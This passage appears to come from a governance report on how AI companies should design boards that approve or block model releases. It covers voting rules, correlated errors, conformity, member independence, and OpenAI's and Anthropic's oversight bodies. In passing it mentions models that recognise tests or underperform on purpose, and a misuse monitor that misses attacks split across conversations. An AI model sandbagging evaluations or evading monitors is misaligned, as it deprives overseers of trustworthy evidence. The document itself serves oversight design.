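The number of objections needed to block a release should also depend on the kind of release. Suppose that holding back a safe model costs $200 million and that an unsafe model could lead to an attack costing $100 billion. If an unsafe model on general sale has a 5% chance of leading to such an attack, the expected damage is $5 billion, or 25 times the cost of a wrong refusal, and two objections should be enough to block. If the company publishes the weights, which it can never recall, the chance might be 20%. The ratio is then 100, and one objection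 should be enough. For a small trial with a 0.5% chance, the ratio is 2.5, and the board could require three objections. All these numbers are guesses, but a company that writes down its own estimates will at least learn whether its directors disagree about the facts or about the costs.

A wrong refusal does less harm when the fallback is milder, such as continued access for vetted firms. This is a reason to require fewer votes to block a release.

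### What shared errors do to the blocking rule

The table assumed that the members err independently. Suppose instead that the file leaves out the flaw for one in three unsafe models, and each member objects to those models 10% of the time, as they would to a safe model. Each member objects to the other unsafe models 85% of the time. Suppose also that one in ten safe models has a frightening but misleading test result, which leads each member to object 55% of the time, compared with 5% for the other safe models. On average, each member still objects to 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, but the members' errors now have a correlation of about 0.5 for unsafe models and 0.25 for safe ones.

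| Members | Objections that block | Unsafe stopped, independent errors | Safe stopped, independent errors | Unsafe stopped, shared errors | Safe stopped, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 94% | 27% | 75% | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 65% | 3% | 64% | 6% |
| 5 | 1 | 99% | 41% | 80% | 30% |
| 5 | 2 | 91% | 8% | 69% | 11% |
| 5 | 3 | 68% | 1% | 65% | 6% |
| 7 | 2 | 98% | 15% | 72% | 14% |
| 7 | 3 | 90% | 3% | 67% | 9% |
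| 9 | 3 | 97% | 5% | 68% | 10% |

When members share errors, the board of five that needs two objections stops 69% of unsafe models instead of 91%. No voting rule in the table makes up for this. Even if one objection is enough, the board misses a fifth of the unsafe models, and when the flaw is missing from the file, any objection that stops the model is due to luck.

Shared errors also weaken the case for requiring two objections to block a release on a five-member board. If one model in ten is unsafe and members err independently, two is the best threshold when an unsafe release is between 3 and 38 times as bad as a wrong refusal. With shared errors, that range shrinks to between about 10 and 16. Above it, one objection should be enough to block, and below it, blocking should take at least three. The three rules produce more similar results when errors are shared, because members tend to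 object together or not at all.

The table also gives a reason to prefer five members to three. If errors are independent, a board of three can stop either 94% of unsafe models and 27% of safe ones, or 65% and 3%. A board of five that needs two objections to block a release falls between these, at 91% and 8%. Moving to seven members and three objections reduces wrong refusals from 8% to 3% and still stops almost as many unsafe models. With shared errors, the same change reduces wrong refusals only from 11% to 9% and lets slightly more unsafe models through.

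### Members who vote against their own judgement

So far we have assumed that each member votes for what the evidence seems to show. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed why a sensible person might not. They modelled a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A release board that one objection can block must be unanimous to release, so releasing an unsafe model corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

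Suppose a member of the board of five sees a warning sign in Heron's file. Out of 1,000 models, this member would see such a sign in 60 of the 100 unsafe ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so Heron has a 40% chance of being unsafe. But the member's vote changes the result only if the other four approve. If they approve because they saw no warning sign, that would happen for only about 1.5 of the 60 unsafe models and 59 of the 90 safe ones. The chance that Heron is unsafe when the objection matters is therefore about 2.5%. A member who reasons this way will object only if they consider an unsafe release more than 38 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

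This is the same 38 as before, because the one-objection and two-objection rules give different results only when exactly one member objects. If the cost ratio is 20, one objection is not enough to justify a refusal, so members have a reason to correct for the one-objection rule by staying silent.

Members won't stay silent every time, because if everybody did, a colleague's approval would carry no information and each member would have a reason to object again. At a ratio of 20, members in equilibrium keep quiet about 13% of the warnings they see. The board then releases 2.5% of unsafe models, compared with 1% if everybody voted honestly. A board of nine releases 3.3%, although it would release only about 0.03% if everybody voted honestly. Similarly, in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a larger jury that must be unanimous to convict can convict more innocent people.

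Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) proved a related result for people who have the same aims but differ in ability. Voting according to their own judgment makes sense for all of them only if the required majority is the best one available, and sometimes not even then. A company that chooses the rule by comparing costs therefore removes one reason for members to vote tactically.

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people, some voting by majority and some needing unanimity. Each person had a private clue about which of two answers was right. Under unanimity, many voted to "convict" when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups still convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer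 predicted. The experimenters could explain both results by assuming that people sometimes make mistakes, since under unanimity a single mistaken vote is enough to acquit.

So letting one member block would probably still reduce unsafe releases, though by less than the table suggests. It would also stop many safe models. In the example at a ratio of 20, the tactical board of five stops 37% of them.

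Discussion can remove the problem when members trust each other and want the same thing. If all five honestly report what they saw, everybody knows before the vote how many warnings there were, and nobody has to guess what a colleague's approval means. They should then agree on the decision whichever voting rule they use.

People who want different things may be less open. A member who wants to launch and needs everybody's vote has a reason not to mention a worrying test record. In Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen discussed later work on deliberation and said that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

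Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence if the chief executive may have captured the board. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts whose judges someone may control, and finds that honest and captured courts are hardest to tell apart when every judge agrees. It uses this to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. A release board should not copy the rule, since management could ask one member for a token objection. But if a board repeatedly approves releases five to nothing, an outsider shouldn't count each vote as five separate endorsements.

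### What research on juries shows about size

American courts provide the largest body of evidence on small decision-making groups, because the US Supreme Court allowed juries of fewer than 12 in the 1970s on condition that they performed as well. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies comparing juries of six and 12, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer and more often failed to reach a verdict. They may also have remembered the testimony more accurately. Saks and Marti concluded that the data did not support the court's view that size made no difference.

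More frequent deadlock is a nuisance in a trial, but on a release board with a consent rule, a deadlock keeps the model at the last stage the board approved. A larger board might therefore be slower but more cautious. Longer discussion would also be useful, if members have the time.

The difference in membership could matter even more. The National Center for State Courts cites a study of 133 municipal trials in California, in which juries of eight were more than twice as likely as juries of 12 to have no black jurors or only one. A small group drawn at random often has no one, or only one person, from a less common background. A company doesn't have to pick its board at random, so it can correct for this in ways that a court can't. The section "Choosing and appointing the members" covers these methods.

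Computer simulations suggest a rough upper limit of 12 to 15 members. Angere, Olsson and Genot modelled juries that exchange evidence before voting and found little benefit from adding more. They also advised against requiring more than a simple majority, which seems to contradict the case for letting two members out of five block a release. But they scored verdicts by a measure designed for juries, and the best rule for a release board depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to refuse a safe one.

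None of this gives an exact number. When the Supreme Court decided that six jurors were enough but five were too few, it had no research comparing the two, according to *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*. Justice Powell wrote that "a line has to be drawn somewhere", though he admitted that the distinction was hard to justify.

### The value of one ally

The calculations assume that a member who sees a problem will object. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) tested how hard it is to disagree with a whole group, using a question that almost nobody gets wrong alone. Groups of seven to nine students looked at a line, and each student said aloud which of three others was the same length. All but one were working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The 123 real participants went along with the group's wrong answers 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter never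 did.

Asch then changed the number of opponents. Participants gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three and 35.1% against four. The rate hardly rose after that, even with 15 opponents. A lone doubter facing four colleagues on a board of five may therefore be under nearly as much pressure as one on a board of 16.

Participants made only a quarter as many mistakes when one other person in the room gave the right answer. When that person instead chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's, participants still made mistakes only 9% of the time. But if an ally supported the participant for six rounds and then joined the majority, mistakes rose to about the level of participants who had never had an ally. They rose less if the ally left the room for an appointment.

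These results support a board of more than three. Suppose Heron has a subtle flaw that each member independently has only a 20% chance of noticing. A member who notices it has a 36% chance of finding at least one ally on a board of three, 59% on a board of five, 74% on a board of seven and 83% on a board of nine. If two objections are needed to block a release, that ally also supplies the second. Having an ally early matters because, according to *A Jury of One*, research on juries consistently finds that the first ballot is strongly related to the final verdict.

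Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, each facing five actors, and still found the effect. Participants answered wrongly 33% of the time, or 25% when they were paid for correct answers. On political questions, 38% of the answers followed the group.

A director deciding about Heron has far more at stake than a student judging the length of a line, but higher stakes may not make the director less likely to conform. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment with 90 people in which rewards for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks and increased it on hard ones. The sample was small, and other studies of rewards have had conflicting results. Still, judging a frontier model is hard, so a company shouldn't assume that directors will resist pressure because the decision is serious. Changing the order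 of voting or keeping votes secret can also reduce the pressure, as explained in "Running the meeting so that doubts are heard".

### Why studies of company boards don't settle it

People who favour small boards often cite Yermack (1996), *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*. It found that, among 452 large American industrial companies from 1984 to 1991, those with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q (roughly, market value divided by the cost of replacing the company's assets). The result held after controlling for size, industry, growth opportunities and other factors. An earlier version, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, covered 792 companies and found that the difference lay between boards of four and ten directors, with little further change above ten.

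In *Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) found that, across all the companies they studied, Q was highest for those with very small or very large boards. Q fell with board size in simple companies and rose with it in complex ones, which need more advice. The number of outside directors accounted for this. In companies that spend heavily on research, Q also rose with the share of directors who worked for the company, perhaps because insiders understand the technology better.

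The findings of Coles and colleagues are a poor basis for designing a release board. They suggest that an AI company, which is complex and spends heavily on research, might want a fairly large board with several insiders. But the study covered whole boards of directors, which advise on strategy, hire chief executives and approve mergers. As in other such studies, the companies chose their own boards, so cause and effect are hard to separate. The measures of complexity are also disputed. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025) criticises earlier studies for relying on crude substitutes, such as a company's size or number of business segments.

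The larger problem is that Q measures what a company is worth to its investors. Suppose that launching Heron would earn the company $2 billion but carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $500 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the launch does more harm than good. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $500 million, and the launch makes it $1.5 billion more valuable. A board that refuses the launch has done its job, but Q is lower than if it had approved, so researchers who judge boards by Q would count it as a bad one.

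### A defensible range

The calculations and experiments point to five to seven members for most release boards. On a board of three, a member with doubts is too unlikely to have an ally, and no voting rule falls between one that stops a quarter of safe models and one that misses a third of unsafe ones. Beyond seven, shared errors cancel most of the benefit of adding members, and the company has to find more people who can read the file. Nobody has tested this range on real release boards, and a well-run board of four or eight would not be a concern.

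On a board of five, two objections should normally block a general release. A board of seven could require two objections, which is more cautious, or three, which is more permissive. One objection should be enough to block steps that the company can't reverse, such as publishing weights, and a simple majority can decide on small trials. These numbers should be set in the board's founding rules, because otherwise someone who knows how the members lean could choose the threshold that gives the result they want.

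Because shared errors weaken the case for requiring two objections, a single objection to a general release should still have some effect. It could hold the model at its present stage for ten working days while testers from outside the company examine the member's concern. The release would then go ahead unless a second member objected, which would probably happen if the testers found a problem. This gives the board new evidence when its members may all have relied on the same incomplete file, and it lets a lone doubter ask for further testing instead of a refusal.

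The company also has to decide how to count absent members. If a release needs four approvals on a board of five and one member is ill, a single objection from the other four will block it. If members make errors independently, the board would then stop 34% of safe models, compared with 8% when all five vote. If the rule instead requires two objections from whoever attends, four members would stop 82% of unsafe models, compared with 91% for five. A trained substitute who reads every file and votes only when a member is away avoids both problems.

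Five members is too few if they can't cover the risks between them. A board might have one expert on biological weapons, one on computer security and three generalists. If Heron's only serious flaw is biological, four of the five may have almost no chance of seeing it. When blocking a release takes two objections, the expert then has to persuade another member. The company can add a second expert for each major risk, which would probably take the board to seven, or it can let one objection block a release when it comes from the member responsible for that risk.

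## Choosing and appointing the members

The voting calculations assumed that every member studies the file and votes on what it shows. Careless appointments can break that assumption. The five-member board described earlier blocks a release if two members object. Honest members object to 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and they err independently. Now suppose some members are so loyal to the chief executive that they approve everything.

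| Members who approve everything | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 8% |
| 1 | 82% | 5% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 36% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

The board can tolerate one such member, but with three it misses almost two-thirds of unsafe models, even though two conscientious members still read every file.

### Insiders and outsiders

An engineer who watched attackers get past Heron's monitor knows what to ask about the new one. An outsider may not, and sees only what is in the file and what the testers report. But an employee on the board votes on a launch that the chief executive wants, and the chief executive sets that employee's pay. OpenAI's first safety committee even included the chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of its four members. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By September Altman had left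 the committee, and Fortune (2024) reported that it could now delay launches.

Insiders can share their knowledge without having a vote if they answer the board's questions and then leave the room before it votes. If insiders do vote, an employee who always votes the same way as their boss is a warning sign. A poorly chosen outsider tends to ask questions only about the summary.

A director who is formally independent may also still have social ties to the chief executive. Companies usually call a director independent if the director has no financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) also counted social ties, such as having attended the same university, served in the military or come from the same region. Among Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005, 87% of boards were independent under the usual test, but only 62% were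 when social ties were included. The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to replace them after poor results.

Few candidates for a release board would pass a strict version of this test. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, knew the founders well enough to attend the company's launch party in 2015. Paul Christiano, the committee's newest member, led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. The people who can interpret a frontier model's test results have mostly worked with each other. A sensible rule would ban ties that give a member something to lose, such as a consulting contract or a relative on the staff, and require members to disclose any others.

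### Technical or general expertise

A board without technical members has to trust the testers' conclusions. If Heron performs poorly on a biology test, a generalist may not think to ask whether the model underperformed on purpose. But specialists can share the industry's blind spots, and a former judge or accident investigator may be quicker to notice that management has changed its argument during a meeting.

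Appointing experts may not make a board more cautious. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) studied American banks before and during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, according to both balance-sheet and stock-market measures. They performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it.

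The experts may still have been good directors. Shareholders gain when a risk pays off and can lose no more than they invested, so a director who understands a profitable risk may serve them by supporting it. An expert on a release board could reason the same way if the board's duty is to the company's value. Expertise helps members judge a risk, but their duty determines whose losses they count. The company should therefore write down the duty before it recruits the experts.

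A board with too little expertise approves files without asking for raw results, and one whose experts mostly come from a single field, such as computer security, spends most of its time on that field and very little on others, such as biology.

### Who makes the appointments

A chief executive who chooses the members has reason to choose agreeable ones. Coles, Daniel and Naveen examined this in *Co-opted Boards* (2014), counting directors as co-opted if they joined after the chief executive took office. In their sample of large American companies from 1996 to 2010, almost half of directors were co-opted on average. Boards with a higher share of co-opted directors were less likely to replace a chief executive after poor results. They also paid the chief executive more, without tying the pay more closely to performance, and their companies invested more. The share of directors who were independent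 and had joined before the chief executive took office explained these differences better than the share who were independent, whenever they had joined.

The full board of directors could make the appointments instead, but then the directors' own independence matters. If the chief executive proposes only one candidate and the directors approve, the chief executive still controls the choice. Members of the safety board could choose their own successors, which keeps management out but lets the board fill up with people who think like its first members. An outside institution, such as a national academy of sciences, could also make the appointments. It has no stake in the launch, but it may be slow and may not know who can do the work.

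A reasonable compromise is for independent directors to choose from an outside institution's shortlist. The chief executive could object to a candidate in writing but not veto one. Signs of a bad appointment process include a seat that stays empty for months, or a new member whom the chief executive announces before the appointers have met any other candidates.

### How much the studies can establish

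As with the research on board size, the main weakness of these three studies is that the directors may not have caused the differences. A bank that had already decided to buy risky mortgage products would want directors who understood them. Minton and colleagues considered one version of this explanation, in which powerful chief executives picked experts to rubber-stamp their plans, and found that it didn't account for their results. Similarly, a run of successes might bring a chief executive both friendly directors and higher pay, without the directors causing the higher pay.

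The measures are also indirect. Two people from the same region may never have met, and a director who joined after the chief executive may still be very critical of them. The outcomes studied are pay, dismissals and bank losses rather than safety decisions, and a director who would overpay a friend might still refuse to release a dangerous model.

A company therefore can't use these studies to estimate how much safer it would become by replacing one director. They are better evidence that boards which look equally independent on paper can behave quite differently. Someone assessing a release board should ask when each member joined, who suggested them, and whom they already knew.

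### Terms, pay and time

Short renewable terms let a company replace members whose knowledge is out of date, which can happen quickly in AI. But a member who wants another term has to please whoever grants it. A long term makes it safer for a member to refuse to approve a release, though the company may be stuck with a poor choice.

A single term of about five years, with one seat opening each year, avoids most of this. The first members would serve one to five years so that their terms don't all end together. As the table shows, guaranteeing approval under the two-objection rule would require four loyal members, which would take four years of appointments but could take a single meeting if terms lasted one year.

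Companies often pay directors partly in shares so that they care about the share price, but a release board has to consider harm to people who own no shares. A member who owns $3 million in shares and expects the price to fall 5% if the board blocks Heron stands to lose $150,000 by objecting. A ban on owning shares should also cover rival companies, because a member who owns a competitor's stock could profit from a refusal. Members should receive the same fee whatever the board decides. If the fee is most of a member's income, the member may be afraid of losing it, and if it is very small, only wealthy people can afford to serve.

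Members who hope to work for the company later also have a reason to avoid displeasing its management. A two-year ban on working for the company after leaving the board would remove most of that incentive, but it would also deter some good candidates.

The work takes more time than most part-time directors expect. If the board examines eight releases a year and each takes a member four days, that is 32 days, and a day a month for minor updates brings the total to 44. The days come at short notice, because the board has only ten working days to decide on each complete file. Someone who runs another company may find that impossible. Missed meetings are the clearest sign that a member has too little time, but a member who attends every meeting and never speaks to a tester may also be short of time.

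Members who sit on other boards can bring useful experience, such as having seen how a drug company handles a failed trial. But those seats also take time and create conflicts of interest. For example, a director of a firm that rents computers to the AI company gains from a big launch. Members can withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict, but someone who has to do this three times a year should probably not be on the safety board.

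### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee appears to have five members as of late 2026.

| Member | Background | Also on the corporation's board? |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; studies how reliably models behave | No, but can attend its meetings |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora; former chief technology officer of Facebook | Yes |
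| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; led the National Security Agency | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; adviser to the US government's AI testing centre | Non-voting observer |

The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Christiano would join the committee, with Kolter still its chair. Inside Philanthropy's profiles of the foundation's directors confirm that D'Angelo is a member. O'Brien counted four members in November 2025, including Nakasone. Seligman's membership is the least certain, because it is inferred from Fortune's September 2024 list and from the committee having the same number of members a year later.

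The committee has a good mix of skills. Kolter and Christiano can judge the technical evidence, Nakasone has experience defending against computer attacks, and Seligman brings legal experience. Nobody on the committee has a career in biology, though biological weapons are one of the main dangers in OpenAI's safety framework. D'Angelo runs a company and Kolter runs a university department, so they may have little time for committee work. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice, but he hoped the committee would be able to hire staff.

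At least four of the five members are co-opted by the measure in *Co-opted Boards*, since D'Angelo is the only director left from the board that dismissed and then reinstated Altman in 2023. But co-option is weak evidence about their loyalty. Christiano, the newest of them, has publicly criticised the industry, including OpenAI.

The overlap with the corporation's board is more of a concern. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman help run the business and also sit on the committee that can interrupt it. On safety questions they are allowed to consider only the mission, but they spend other meetings on revenue and competition. Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, on directors who sit on both boards: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The overlap also helps, because these members hear about a launch early and can raise concerns where the company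 makes its plans.

Kolter, the chair, sits only on the foundation's board, as the agreement with California requires. Christiano's position is similar, though the agreement doesn't require it of him. Their power depends on the committee's voting rule, which OpenAI has not made public. They can block a release without help from anyone on the corporation's board if two objections are enough, but they need another member if the rule requires three.

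Even the foundation's directors are not completely detached from OpenAI's profits. The foundation owns 26% of the corporation, so they will have more to spend on curing diseases if the corporation does well. A director could sincerely believe that releasing Heron would save lives by funding grants. The duty to consider only the mission doesn't exclude that argument, so the committee's own rules should exclude it.

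### Christiano's two jobs

Christiano is keeping his government post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026) overstates his role by calling him the head of the center, but it raises a fair question about conflicts of interest. A footnote to the foundation's announcement partly answers it by saying that Christiano will recuse himself, in his government role, from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

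This protects the government's tests, because he can't go easy on an OpenAI model or be hard on a rival's. But the centre loses his help with some of its most important work.

Christiano's recusal does not apply to his votes on the committee, and it would make little sense if it did, since he joined to judge OpenAI's models. But he could face conflicts there. He may have seen other companies' confidential results in his earlier government work, which he can't share even if they would help the committee assess a threat. OpenAI and the centre might also disagree about how early the government should see a new model. The announcement gives no rule for either case. A simple rule would require Christiano to withdraw from any decision about OpenAI's dealings with the centre, and to tell the chair, without details, if he has relevant information that he can't discuss.

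### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors. It has four trustees and an empty seat, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Chris Stubbs is a physicist who advises the US government on defence. Bernanke joined in July 2026 and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees are new.

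Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees in office have chosen new ones, as the directors of some hospitals do (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). They do so "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Fontaine's appointment. Consultation could mean anything from telling the company as a courtesy to letting it informally veto a candidate. Kevin Frazier, a law programme director, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

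loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that trustees serve for only one year at a time. A trustee who annoys the others can therefore be gone within months, though at least it is fellow trustees who decide, not management. In early October, before the prospectus came out, loops also pointed out that the agreement governing the Trust was not public and might contain further rules on choosing trustees.

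The pay rules are strict. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) stated when Bernanke joined, and Quartz (2026) reports that they are paid only for their time and service. The rules on later jobs look weaker. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But his move shows future trustees that they can go straight from overseeing the company to working for its management.

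Critics also question the trustees' expertise. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This gap matters less when the trustees choose directors, which requires judgement about people, than when they have to approve a Risk Report, as they sometimes do. To approve one, they would need either a fifth trustee who can interpret the evidence or advisers who don't work for the company.

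The directors they have elected are generalists too. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, names the two members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how a regulated industry tests dangerous products, but he also has Novartis to run. The committee also has only two members, so a member with doubts has no ally on it if the other disagrees.

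Empty seats also weaken the appointing body's control. Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had elected, left Anthropic's board in May 2026, and loops reports that nobody had replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust had gone about five months without the majority it had the right to choose.

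### Whether a very worried member helps

Christiano's appointment is the clearest test of whether a board benefits from a member who is much more worried than the others. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. The foundation welcomed him as someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. 凤凰网 asks whether the appointment is a real commitment or another public relations gesture. The headline of Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) shows how easily such a member can be labelled.

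If only votes matter, a cautious member can help, but an extremely cautious one helps no more. On the earlier scale, 0 is an unrestricted release of Heron and 10 is no release. Four members favour 3, 4, 5 and 7, and two objections block a proposal, so the second most cautious member decides. If the fifth member is at 4, the deciding member is at 5, and the chief executive can still get the release he or she wants, at 2. If the fifth is at 8, the deciding member is at 7, and the chief executive has to offer 4. A fifth member at 10 gives the same result as one at 8, because the deciding member is still at 7.

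The argument against appointing such a member is that their objections would be less persuasive. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe. An objection from an ordinary member raises the chance that a model is unsafe to 40%. An objection from a very worried member, who objects to 95% of unsafe models and 70% of safe ones, raises it only to 13%. The other members would be right to take this objection less seriously, and after a year they may stop listening. The chief executive may also tell the board less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts for boards that seem likely to interfere.

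But a worried member's approval is also more informative. It lowers the estimated chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 2%, compared with 5% for an ordinary member's approval. A company that wants to convince sceptics should therefore value a worried member who sometimes approves releases. This also gives the member bargaining power, because management will improve the safeguards to get an approval that sceptics find convincing. Christiano has tried to stop OpenAI from gaining credibility merely because he joined, by writing that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

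If one member objected to everything, any one of the other four could block a release under the two-objection rule, just as when a member is absent and a release still needs four approvals. The board would then refuse about a third of safe models.

A member's level of worry matters less than whether their vote changes with the evidence. Christiano's statement gives some reason to expect that his will, since he calls his own forecasts uncertain and wants outsiders to judge companies by results they can check. A company considering a similar candidate could ask which test results would persuade them to approve a model like Heron. Candidates who can't think of any would probably have more influence as outside critics. Enthusiasts should likewise be able to describe a result that would make them refuse.

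### A sample board of five

This board is for a company that worries mainly about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. No member is an employee, and only one sits on the company's board.

| Seat | Who might fill it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | A former aviation or nuclear safety regulator | Needs help with AI test results |
| AI testing | A researcher who evaluates models at a university or non-profit | Probably has friends at the company |
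| Computer security | The recently retired head of security at a large bank | Knowledge dates quickly |
| Biological risk | A public health scientist with laboratory experience | Has little to add on many files |
| Company director | An independent member of the company's board | Has to consider profits in the other role |

The chair should be someone who has already told a powerful organisation that it could not go ahead. Technical knowledge matters less in this seat, because the chair's main job is to make management prove its case and to notice when it hasn't.

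The AI researcher reads the raw test records for signs that a model recognised a test or underperformed on purpose. This seat best suits a very worried member, because others will find it harder to dismiss worries backed by technical knowledge. The researcher's university should not take large grants from the company.

The security expert can tell whether the methods Heron used in its 62 completed hacking tasks would work against a real bank, and the biologist can judge whether Heron's answers would help someone make a weapon. Either specialist should be able to block a release alone on grounds within their own field.

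The company director knows about delays, contracts and promises to customers that never appear in the file, and can take a dispute to the full board. One such member is useful, but three would give a majority to people who also have duties as company directors, as at OpenAI.

The company could give each finalist the file for an old release with one important page missing, such as the results from the rounds of attack that the monitor failed. A candidate who asks for the missing results within a day is probably a better choice than one with a more impressive career who recommends approval without them.

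## Running the meeting so that doubts are heard

A member who spots a problem in the file helps the board only if the other members hear about it. Members of a group often fail to share what they know, even when everyone is honest and wants the best decision.

### How groups lose information

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of both. In some groups every student read all the facts, while in the others each student's sheet omitted some. In one version, each sheet listed only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. The four sheets together contained every fact, and the experimenters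 warned students that others in their group might know things they didn't.

When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose option A, but only 18% did when the facts were split among members. All seven of the split-information groups that chose A had at least two members who preferred it before the discussion, so talking did little to reveal A's strengths to groups that had missed them.

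Psychologists call a decision a hidden profile when the best choice becomes clear only if members pool facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus give two reasons why groups miss that choice. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all five members of a board comes up 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), while a fact known to one member comes up 40% of the time. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes that groups also repeat shared facts more often, which can make those facts seem more important.

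Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had them all. Larger groups talked longer and covered more of the facts everyone knew, but not necessarily more of the facts only one person knew. Adding members to a release board may therefore not bring out more of the facts only one member knows.

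Most of this research used students, but experienced directors do no better. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, eight (19%) chose the best candidate. When most of a group favoured the same candidate at the start, the group chose that candidate 83% of the time. The directors still rated their satisfaction with the decision process at about 5.5 out of 7, and groups that chose well were no more satisfied than groups that chose badly. A release board's satisfaction with a meeting is therefore poor evidence that the meeting went well.

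Having several AI agents read and discuss the file wouldn't necessarily help. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found that groups of language models also fail to pool what they know, and *Consilience* (2026) describes existing remedies as partial.

### Three worrying facts and no objection

Suppose Heron's developer has repaired the monitor and wants to put the model on general sale. All five board members have read the same reassuring summary, but three of them each know something that the others don't:

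- The AI researcher has seen in the raw test records that the monitor judges each conversation separately, so it can miss an attack spread over several.
- The security expert knows that one of Heron's hacking methods works on old payment software that many banks can't replace before spring.
- The company director has heard that new customers will get accounts for a month before anyone checks their identity.

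Together, the facts mean that a criminal could open several accounts under false names, divide an attack among them, and use it on banks that have no defence yet. Each fact seems tolerable alone because the researcher assumes the company would recognise a customer who kept trying, the security expert assumes the monitor would catch the method, and the director assumes the monitor makes identity checks less urgent.

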